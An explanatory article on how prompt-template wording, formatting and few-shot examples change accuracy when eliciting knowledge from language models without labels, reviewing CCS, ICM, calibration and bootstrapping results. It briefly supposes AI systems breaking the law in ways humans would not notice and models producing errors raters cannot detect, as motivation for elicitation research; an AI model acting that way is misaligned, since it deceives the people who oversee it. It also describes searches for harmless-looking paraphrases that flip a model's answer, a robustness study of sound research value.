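# Prompt template sensitivity in unsupervised elicitation of language-model knowledge

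## What is unsupervised elicitation, and what does a prompt template do in it?

Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to get a language model to perform a task accurately without giving it correct answers for that task. It assumes that the model has already learned much of what it needs from its training text, and that this knowledge only has to be drawn out. Every method for doing this turns data points into model input with a prompt template, which is fixed text, written by a person, with slots for each question and candidate answer. Accuracy can change a good deal when only the template changes. This dependence, called template sensitivity, is awkward for methods whose main appeal is that they need no human supervision.

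### Why anyone wants answers without labels

People usually train models to answer well by writing good answers for them to imitate or by rating the answers they give. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe how both methods go wrong. A model trained to imitate human text picks up its misconceptions along with its facts, and a model trained to get high ratings may produce errors the raters can't detect. They expected that scale alone wouldn't help, because a larger model would still have the same flawed training objective.

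The problem is worse on tasks that people do badly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which a man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. A language model reached about 80% both with correct labels for other pairs and with labels it had generated itself. It did markedly worse with the annotators' labels, which were a less reliable guide to the task than what the model had already learned.

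In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) consider a more serious use, which is to catch AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody could check the answers in such cases, so a method might fail without anyone knowing.

### Reading an answer off a base model

Most of this work uses base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It has no separate output for whether it treats a claim as true, so an experimenter writes text that should continue with one word if the claim is true and another if it is false, then compares the probabilities of the two words.

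For school mathematics problems, Canavan and colleagues used this template, where the curly brackets mark the slots:

```
Question: {question}
Claim: {choice}
I think this claim is
```

The truth score is the log-probability of True minus the log-probability of False, both taken where the text breaks off. A score above zero counts as True.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The table gives invented probabilities for a right claim and a wrong one, first under the template above and then with the line "Is the given claim True or False?" added before the template's last line.

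| Template | Claim | P(True) | P(False) | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Canberra | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| As above | Sydney | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| With the extra line | Canberra | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| With the extra line | Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 |

Under the first template, both scores are positive, so the model appears to classify the Sydney claim as true and gets only one of the two claims right. Under the second template, it gets both right. The model is the same in both cases, and it scored Canberra higher even under the first template. A cut-off of 0.7 instead of zero would have separated the two claims. Moving the cut-off to cancel a lean toward one answer is called calibration. The truth score also ignores the 60% of the probability that went to words other than True and False (perhaps "correct" or "a") under the first template.

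### The parts of a template

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) define an instruction template in *State of What Art?* as a string with placeholders for the input. Writing one involves several choices, most of which the writer makes without noticing.

| Choice | In the template above | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction wording | "I think this claim is" | "Is this claim correct?" |
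| Persona | none | an expert, a helpful assistant |
| Answer tokens | True, False | Yes, No; Positive, Negative |
| Order of options | options not listed | "True or False?", "False or True?" |
| Worked examples | none | any number, in any order, with correct, random or model-made labels |
| Separators | colon and space | space alone; tab |
| Spaces and line breaks | each field on its own line | all on one line; a space at the very end |

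A prompt with no worked examples is zero-shot, and one with several is few-shot. Using several examples requires further choices, including what to put between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 different punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) define a formal grammar for prompt formats in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. A field in their grammar consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules cover capital letters, the joins between fields, and the numbering of options as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they follow the same rules with the same descriptors, so they differ only in ways that no human reader would think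 change the meaning. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) makes finer distinctions, testing the mark between a descriptor and its value separately from the whitespace between the sentence and its label.

One of these choices, whether the prompt ends with a space, can be invisible on the page. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found a stray space at the end of the prompts Wen and colleagues had used. The tokenizer of Llama, Meta's family of open models, usually joins a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends with a space makes the model more likely to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is", the model continued with Paris, but when a space was added to the end, it continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain.

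### Where the template enters each method

In zero-shot prompting, the experimenter fills the template's slots, runs the model once on the resulting text, and reads the probabilities of the answer tokens at the end. The answer comes directly from those probabilities, so any wording that shifts them can change the answer.

Consistency probes use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, rather than its output probabilities. The template supplies the text that produces these activations. Burns and colleagues fill in a zero-shot template twice, once with each of two opposite answers, to make a contrast pair. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then fits a simple linear function of the activations to give the two halves confident and opposite scores. They normally take the activations at the last token, by which point the model may have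 processed every word of the template.

Coherence maximization searches for a whole set of labels at once. In Wen and colleagues' version, internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search favours labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no stated logical rule. The model predicts each label from a prompt that lists the other labeled examples one after another. Every example fills its own copy of the template, so a flaw in the template recurs in all of them.

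### Measuring sensitivity

Researchers measure template sensitivity by running the same model on the same questions under several templates and comparing the accuracies. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 templates per dataset, took the standard deviation of accuracy across them for each model, and averaged over datasets. Sclar and colleagues report the range, which they call the spread, by subtracting the worst template's accuracy from the best's. Trying more templates can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range from ten sampled formats is a lower bound. A third measure is the best template's accuracy minus the average, which is roughly the accuracy gained by choosing a template well instead of at random. Because this gap differs between models, which model looks better can depend on whether they are compared by best or average accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues found that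 LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones on a set of simple language tasks when each had its best template, but were behind on average because the LLaMA models did poorly with many paraphrases.

Different measures of template sensitivity can give very different impressions of the same data. Su and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and varied the character between the examples. Accuracy averaged 69.3% and ran from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. That is a range of 45.6 points, but the standard deviation is only 8.8, and the best character beats the average by 9.3. Most of the range comes from the question mark, which sits about four standard deviations below the mean and accounts for more than half the variance. A reader who sees only the range will therefore overestimate how much accuracy usually varies with punctuation, but the standard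 deviation alone doesn't reveal that a plausible character can roughly halve accuracy.

All these figures depend on golden labels, the benchmark's own correct answers. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), a grader records Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if the model answers question *j* correctly with template *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the template's score summarizes those marks over all the questions. The grader can't assign the marks without the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate with labels that would not exist for tasks beyond human ability. Someone with such a task can't compute the standard deviation or the range, and can't know whether their own template performs like the one with the at sign or the one with the question mark.

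They could measure something weaker, such as how consistent a model's answers are when the instruction is rephrased. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) have a model answer the same item under 30 rephrasings of the instruction, average the predictions, and compute the entropy of that average, scaled from 0 (the same answer every time) to 1 (answers spread evenly over the options). This needs no labels, but as they point out, it need not track accuracy. In their results on CommitmentBank, a three-way classification task, Llama 3 with a plain task description and Mixtral with one example per class were about equally consistent, scoring 0.018 and 0.017. But the models' F1 scores, a measure close to accuracy here, were 0.92 and 0.65.

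### Two jobs

A template specifies which question is meant and puts the model in a state to answer it well. It can do one of these well and the other badly.

LIAR, a dataset of political statements, can be used to isolate the template's first job, which is to specify the question. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues wrote two templates for it that differ almost only in the claim the model has to judge, which is that the statement is politically left-wing in one and factually correct in the other. For the same statement, the right answer can be True under one template and False under the other. Nothing else in the input indicates which question the experimenter means.

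Wen and colleagues tested a case where the template doesn't say what makes an answer correct. They made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, though the model presumably could have spotted the word "sun" easily if it had been told to look for it.

The second job shows up when templates that plainly ask for the same thing get different scores. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had versions of GPT-3 translate French into English and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On the larger of two models, a zero-shot prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 paper scored 18.7, while a bare layout with just the names of the two languages and colons scored 33.3. They also tried a prompt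 describing a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates" the phrase. It scored 26.5 on the smaller model, up from 23.5 with the bare layout, but made little difference on the larger one, where it scored 32.9. This is a single translation task, so the sizes of these differences shouldn't carry much weight, but Reynolds and McDonell offer a good explanation for them. A base model predicts how a text would continue given everyone who might have written it, so praising the translator makes a good translation a more likely continuation, even though it adds nothing about what to translate.

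Worked examples can serve both purposes. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that examples make it easier for the model to pick up the task, its format and the answer tokens, even when their labels are random. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes this recognition of a familiar task from learning a new rule from the examples, which requires meaningful labels.

In supervised learning, the labels mostly define the task, so the template hardly needs to. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports that models learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another did as well with an irrelevant sentence in the template as with a proper instruction. The labeled examples had presumably made the task mostly clear, but the models did worse with templates that asked for a different task, such as judging sentiment. Without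 labels, the template alone has to specify the question. Canavan and colleagues describe steering without supervision as a setting where "the prompt is the only element that LLMs can rely on" to avoid a misleading feature of the data.

In practice, one change of wording often affects both jobs. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) includes a test on Reuters news articles in which the model decides separately whether each topic applies. Asking whether the article "expresses" a topic gave an F1 score of 60.6 out of 100, and asking whether the topic was the article's main one gave 80.5. The gain seems to come from the first job, since an article about wheat doesn't "express" wheat in any normal sense. But on European legal documents, a similar change from "express" to "main legal topic" lowered the score from 11.9 to 9.3. Scores like these don't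 show whether the model answered a different question or answered the intended one badly. To tell which, an experimenter needs data like LIAR, with labels for the rival question as well as the intended one.

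## How much do wording and answer format change zero-shot accuracy?

Zero-shot answers are read directly from the probabilities of the answer tokens, and a template can shift those probabilities in several ways unrelated to the question.

### How a template moves the answer

The simplest problem is a bias toward one answer token, as in the invented Canberra and Sydney example above, where the first template made both claims count as true. Sclar and colleagues report what looks like an extreme case. The task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype (gender, profession, race and religion). Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get about 25%, so confusion alone can't explain the lower score. A model that chose the same rare category nearly every time could score that badly.

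A model can also put probability on words that mean the same as the answers being compared. Suppose a template ends with "Is this claim correct?" and the experimenter compares True with False. The natural reply to that question is Yes or No, so a model might give Yes 60%, No 25%, True 2% and False 3% (these numbers are invented). The truth score is then ln(0.02/0.03) = −0.41, and the claim counts as false, even though Yes got more than twice the probability of No. The comparison uses only 5% of the probability, and a small change of wording could reverse it.

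With some prompt layouts, a base model may continue with another question or a line of code instead of an answer. Sclar and colleagues call this degeneration. Over 53 tasks with ten formats each, they correlated accuracy with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76 for two LLaMA-2 models and between 0.93 and 0.96 for two Falcon models, so the bad formats for Falcon were mostly ones that failed to get an answer at all. These formats may have seldom come before an answer in the training documents, but the correlations don't show this.

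### Figures from 2022

Burns and colleagues measured the overall effect as a baseline for their method. They made two-option tasks from ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. Each dataset had 8 to 13 templates and up to 1,000 examples, split equally between the two answers. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, averaged over templates and datasets, with the standard deviation across templates in brackets.

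| Model | Zero-shot | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (5.7) | 64.3 (6.2) |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 (8.2) | 76.3 (6.0) |
| GPT-J | 53.2 (5.2) | 56.0 (5.2) |
| T5 | 55.4 (5.7) | 58.8 (6.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 (9.6) | 80.4 (7.1) |
| Mean of the five | 62.8 (6.9) | 67.2 (6.1) |

They also tested a sixth model, T0, but left it out of the mean because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

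A coin would get 50% on these tasks. The average template beat the coin by 12.8 points before calibration, and the standard deviation across templates was more than half of that. (For CCS, their own method, the same table gives a standard deviation of 3.2.)

These models are old and were trained in different ways. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions by continuing a text, so Burns and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another and used those judgments as answers. UnifiedQA had been trained on question answering. GPT-J is the clearest example of a base model here, but I would not read its low standard deviation as robustness, because its accuracy was barely above chance and a bad template could not lower it much.

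### Calibration by hand

Burns and colleagues count an example as positive if its score for the positive answer exceeds its score for the negative one by more than a threshold γ. They calibrate γ so that exactly half the examples come out positive, which requires no correct labels for individual examples.

Four example claims have score margins of 2.1, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The table shows their labels at two thresholds, with two possible answer keys.

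| Margin | Label at γ = 0 | Label at γ = 1.25 | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | True | True | True | True |
| 1.6 | True | True | True | False |
| 0.9 | True | False | False | False |
| 0.4 | True | False | False | False |

Under key A, two claims are true. A threshold of zero labels every claim True and gets 50% accuracy. Any threshold between 0.9 and 1.6 splits the claims evenly, and the midpoint, 1.25, gets 100%. The model's scores already ranked both true claims above the false ones, so the errors at zero came only from the threshold.

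Under key B, only one claim in four is true. The margins are the same, so calibration picks the same threshold, which now labels one false claim True, for an accuracy of 75%. Answering False every time would also get 75%. A threshold of 1.85 would get 100%, but the margins alone give no reason to choose 1.85 over 1.25. To make that choice, the experimenter has to know or assume what share of the claims is true.

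If a share *p* of the claims is true and the method labels half of them True, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − |*p* − ½|, however good the model is. When a four-option question is split into four separate claims, one in four is true and the ceiling is 75%. When one in a hundred is true, the ceiling is 51%, and true claims may be even rarer in a search through an AI system's actions for crimes. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so the assumption that half the claims are true held. That assumption requires much less information than a full set of labels, but someone still has to supply it.

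Even with balanced data, calibration improved accuracy more than it reduced template sensitivity. It raised mean accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered the standard deviation across templates by only 0.8, and for RoBERTa and T5 the standard deviation rose. One likely reason is that a template with a strong enough bias toward one answer gives every example the same label, so it scores exactly 50% on balanced data however well it ranks the claims. Several such templates have the same accuracy before calibration but different accuracies afterward if some rank the claims better than others. Calibration also can't correct a template that ranks the claims in the wrong order, because it only moves the decision threshold.

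### FormatSpread

The templates in the 2022 experiment differed in wording as well as layout, so some may have differed slightly in meaning. Sclar and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the format. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates formats that are equivalent under the grammar described in the previous section. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their results are not zero-shot, because every prompt contained one or five worked examples, which stayed the same across formats.

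With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points. For a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest gap on any task was 76 points. The typical variation is smaller than these gaps suggest. With 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, the median standard deviation was about 4 points.

Scoring hundreds of formats on every example takes a lot of compute, so FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and the uncertainty in that estimate, randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format, and tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch. It uses half its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 40,000 evaluations, an eighth of what testing every format on 1,000 examples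 per task would take, the median gap between the best and worst formats found was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers could rank the answer options by probability for LLaMA but had to match GPT-3.5's written output.

A format that beats another on one model often loses to it on a different model. This matters when an experimenter has no labels and wants to reuse a format that did well on a labeled task or with another model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61%.

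Improving a template through a series of small changes is also unreliable, because a change that raises accuracy gives little reason to expect the next one to help. Sclar and colleagues made two successive single changes to a format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what they would expect if the three accuracies (before, between and after the changes) came in random order.

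### Is the scoring at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A rigid scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. A template that happens to elicit the expected form will then score higher, even if the model's answers are correct just as often with other templates.

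One study tested seven models, all instruction-tuned or commercial, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Its rigid scoring method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities of the answer options. The alternative let the model write a reply and had a second language model judge whether it matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with the rigid method and 0.5 with the alternative. The rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

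This is strong evidence that some published figures exaggerate how much a model's knowledge depends on the template, but individual answers can still change with the template. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's replies to 50 questions. Across the 12 templates, the replies were either all correct or all wrong for 73% of questions. For GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and someone eliciting labels wants the individual answers.

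Accuracy also depends on which rigid rule a researcher uses. Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options in most of their tests, but also checked whether the model's written output began with the right answer. The written check was more sensitive to format, with a median gap between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. In the stereotype task, which format was better depended on the rule. The format with colons got 4.3% when they compared probabilities and 61.2% on written output, while the one without colons got 82.6% and 33.2%.

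Unsupervised methods mostly rely on the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. Examples include the truth score, ICM, which depends on the probabilities of fixed labels, and the zero-shot baseline in Burns and colleagues, which compares the average log-probability of each label's tokens. CCS reads activations, so the dispute doesn't directly apply to it. Scoring errors are harder to dismiss as artifacts in unsupervised elicitation than in a benchmark test, where a bad scoring rule misreports answers the model could have given properly. Unsupervised elicitation uses the scoring rule to produce the answers, so if the template leads the model to put its probability on Yes while the experimenter reads True and False, the resulting label is wrong.

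The judge used by Hua and colleagues can't simply replace this scoring, because it is given the correct answer and both interprets the reply and checks it against that answer. A second model could do only the interpretation, converting "that's right" to True without being given the correct answer. This could reasonably work for an instruction-tuned model that answers in sentences, but it is less promising for a base model, which may not answer at all. It also doesn't provide probabilities for methods that need them.

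A simpler remedy may be to name the allowed answers in the template. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, judge whether products matched shopping queries and asked it to reply Relevant or Irrelevant. The model gave a valid label more than 99% of the time. Across ten paraphrases of the instruction, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.2 points when scoring written answers and 1.4 points when comparing probabilities, and mean accuracy was almost identical. So comparing probabilities doesn't necessarily increase sensitivity to wording, at least when a tuned model is told clearly which words to use.

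### Instruction-tuned models since 2025

Rewording the prompt now has quite a small effect on the average accuracy of the larger instruction-tuned models. In a second experiment, Choi had Qwen3 models of three sizes rank passages by how well they answered a search query, again with ten paraphrases of one instruction. Choi scored the rankings with nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the score across paraphrases was 0.091 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.033 for the 4-billion model and 0.013 for the 8-billion model. The smallest model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

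A constant bias toward Relevant can't affect these figures, because it would raise every passage's margin by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The paraphrases must therefore have changed the order of the passages. Calibration can't remove this part of template sensitivity, which shrank sharply with model size.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples. The table shows how many accuracy points each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

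| Model | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Typos and spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. These two columns come closest to measuring template sensitivity, because they don't change the question itself. The typos were in the question, where each word had a 50% chance of getting one, so that column reflects the effect of careless typing more than that of the template. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made some questions easier by standardizing their language.

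The two commercial models lost less than two points when the prompt was padded, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than twenty. But GPT-5 did worse with added context, so a model that is barely affected by stray line breaks may still be sensitive to a persona.

Correctness on individual questions remained less stable than these averages suggest. Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in correctness into differences in difficulty between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for over 25% of the variation for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the differences between versions may be ordinary randomness in the model's output.

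Larger models aren't more robust to every kind of prompt change. Su and colleagues varied the character between worked examples and found that MMLU accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. On a common-sense benchmark, the gap grew from 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 40 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Few people would choose the characters that performed worst, but the ampersand and the hash sign, which people do use as separators, also lowered accuracy.

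Harmless-looking changes to a prompt can have a very large effect on a model's answer if someone selects them for that purpose. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put an irrelevant story about a walk before a moral question and paraphrased the story sentence by sentence. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability of 6% after the original story and 99.93% after a paraphrase chosen to elicit that answer. With GPT-5.6-terra, a commercial reasoning model, two sets of typos in a similar story gave "yes" rates of 31% and 87%. These are extremes from a deliberate search, and the question has no factual answer that would keep the model's response stable. Across the non-reasoning models they tested, the gap between the extreme prompts was about ten times the standard deviation for random ones. An experimenter who writes one sensible template is unlikely to find such an extreme by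 accident, but one who searches through thousands for a desired result might.

The newer results suggest that sensitivity to plain rewording has fallen considerably in large instruction-tuned models, while sensitivity to odd formatting has fallen less evenly. How much instruction tuning contributed to this is less clear. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity largely intact. As an example of high sensitivity in a tuned model, it cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

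### Base models

Recent evidence is more limited for base models, which most unsupervised elicitation relies on. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 50 open models and five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Almost all the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models. Larger models were also less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and adding one worked example reduced sensitivity considerably.

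They broke down the model's log-odds for the correct answer into contributions from sets of words in the question and options, then measured how much each contribution, rather than accuracy, changed between two templates. If a set contributes *a* under one template and *b* under the other, the change is |*a* − *b*| divided by the average of |*a*| and |*b*|. This is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the contribution switches sign.

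One question asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template moved the combined contribution of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, a change of 0.03 on this scale. The combined contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a change of 2 on the same scale.

Averaged over the larger contributions, the scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, a base model. Even the best model looks unstable on this scale, partly because contributions can shift a lot without changing the answer. Models whose answers are more consistent across templates tend to have lower scores, so the ranking is informative, but the scores don't measure how many points of accuracy a change of template could add or remove.

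The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear in older accuracy figures. Sclar and colleagues found large gaps between formats for both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and concluded that tuning doesn't remove the sensitivity. Tuning may still reduce it in most models without bringing it close to zero. The gaps of a point or two that some large tuned models now show are a poor guide to how much a base model's accuracy will vary across the same templates.

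## What do few-shot examples and their layout add when the labels are random?

An experimenter without correct answers can still put worked examples in the prompt by labeling them at random. This often raises accuracy a good deal. Even with wrong labels, the examples show what an input looks like, where the answer goes, which words count as answers and roughly what kind of task it is.

### What the examples show

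*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts containing 16 correctly labeled examples with prompts whose labels were drawn at random from the same label set. It tested six language models, including the largest GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and the models usually still scored well above their zero-shot results.

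They then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in the usual arrangement, where the model predicts the label from the input. When the examples listed only inputs or only labels, the model did about as badly as with no examples.

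Models seem to treat the labels as a list of permitted answers. In *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), small base models decided whether descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" fit a dog or a cat, after seeing eight labeled examples. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on the dog descriptions was 12% or lower for all six models, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. So random labels probably help in part because a random draw usually includes both answers.

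*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a quick reply to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, fitted a line to accuracy against the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. It found that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. Random labels on a two-way task are about half right, so this slope implies a loss of around 15 points, far more than the 2.6 in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. The slope was slightly negative on some datasets and 0.8 on one for hate speech. It was lowest where the model could barely do the task even with correct labels. That may explain part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues note that several of their models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

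### Random labels on elicitation tasks

Shrivastava and colleagues applied the idea to unsupervised elicitation, to find out which parts of ICM account for its results. They used base models and the same four datasets as Wen and colleagues. For each test question, they drew examples from the training set and labeled half of them True and half False at random.

| Dataset | What the model judges | Model | Effect of random labels |
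|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | which of two replies to a user is better | Llama 3.1 70B | one example gets within a point of correct labels |
| GSM8K | whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right | Llama 3.1 8B | four examples add about 10 points |
| TruthfulQA | answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | Llama 3.1 70B | four examples add about 13 points |
| Gender | which of two blog posts a man wrote | Llama 3.1 70B | accuracy falls below zero-shot |

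They summarize each method by the share of a gap that it closes:

R = (a<sub>method</sub> − a<sub>zero-shot</sub>) / (a<sub>golden</sub> − a<sub>zero-shot</sub>)

Here *a* is accuracy, and "golden" means a prompt with many correctly labeled examples. With two randomly labeled examples, R was between 53% and 93% on the first three datasets.

On GSM8K, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, so zero-shot accuracy must have been around 51%. Each test question came with one right and one wrong solution, which means guessing would get 50% and the zero-shot prompt had elicited almost nothing. More random examples didn't help, whereas adding correctly labeled ones kept improving accuracy, to about 68% with 16 examples. R for the four random examples is therefore roughly 10/17, or 59%.

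Other research is consistent with a limit on how much randomly labeled examples can help. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), which covers models with newer architectures, reports that adding examples helped only when most of the labels were correct, and that accuracy mostly leveled off after eight examples.

A poor zero-shot template also raises R for any method that adds examples. On the Gender dataset, Wen and colleagues measured about 65% zero-shot and 80% with golden labels, a gap of 15 points. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, a gap of 3 points, and suspect that differences in prompt format explain part of the change. A method that scored 76% would close 73% of the wider gap but a third of the narrower one.

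### Bootstrapping

Random labels can't tell the model anything about which claims are true, but its own predictions might. Bootstrapping uses the predictions from one round as the example labels in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Label a random batch of training examples zero-shot.
2. Draw eight of them with their predicted labels, four True and four False, and use them as the examples in a prompt that labels a new batch.
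3. Draw 128 examples from the new batch, again half True and half False, and use them in the prompt for the test questions.

If the predictions are right more often than chance, the examples in the next prompt contain some real information, and the next predictions can improve further. On TruthfulQA, each round moved accuracy closer to what golden labels achieved. GSM8K needed at least two rounds to improve much, probably because its zero-shot labels were close to random, which made the first round nearly the same as using random labels. On Alpaca, there was almost no room to improve on random labels. On Gender, where random labels lowered accuracy, one round was enough to match golden labels.

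Extra rounds or examples added a point or two at most. Keeping only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions from each batch of 512 helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two.

Enforcing logical consistency between rounds helped more. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that reach different numbers can't both be right, so for each problem the procedure labels the solution with the highest truth score, and any others that reach the same number, as True and the rest as False. If no score is above zero, it labels them all as False. For Alpaca, it labels the higher-scoring of the two opposite claims as True and the other as False. Bootstrapping with consistency closed 83–100% of the gap to many-shot prompting with golden labels.

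The TruthfulQA part of that result is suspect because its consistency rule, which Shrivastava and colleagues took from Wen and colleagues, groups answers by whether their correct labels match. If the model has high confidence in its label for one answer in a group, the rule can reveal the correct labels for the others.

Shrivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned models on labels made in these ways. They labeled 512 training examples, fine-tuned on them, labeled the next 512 with the updated model, and repeated this for three passes through the training set. They then tested the fine-tuned model zero-shot. Labels from random few-shot prompts closed 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels, and consistent bootstrapping closed 91–99%. Even zero-shot labels came close to golden ones on Alpaca and GSM8K once consistency was enforced. This suggests much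 of the zero-shot error came from the cut-off between True and False, since picking the highest-scoring answer depends less on that cut-off.

On GSM8K and Alpaca, increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with golden labels by around 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Labeling the whole training set once at the start prevented the collapse but still gave no gain over the small set. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to a large fine-tuning run teaching the model something new as well as drawing out what it already knows. If so, unsupervised labels come close to golden ones only when there is little to learn from the labels.

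### Order, recency and majority

The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labeled sentences from film reviews and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

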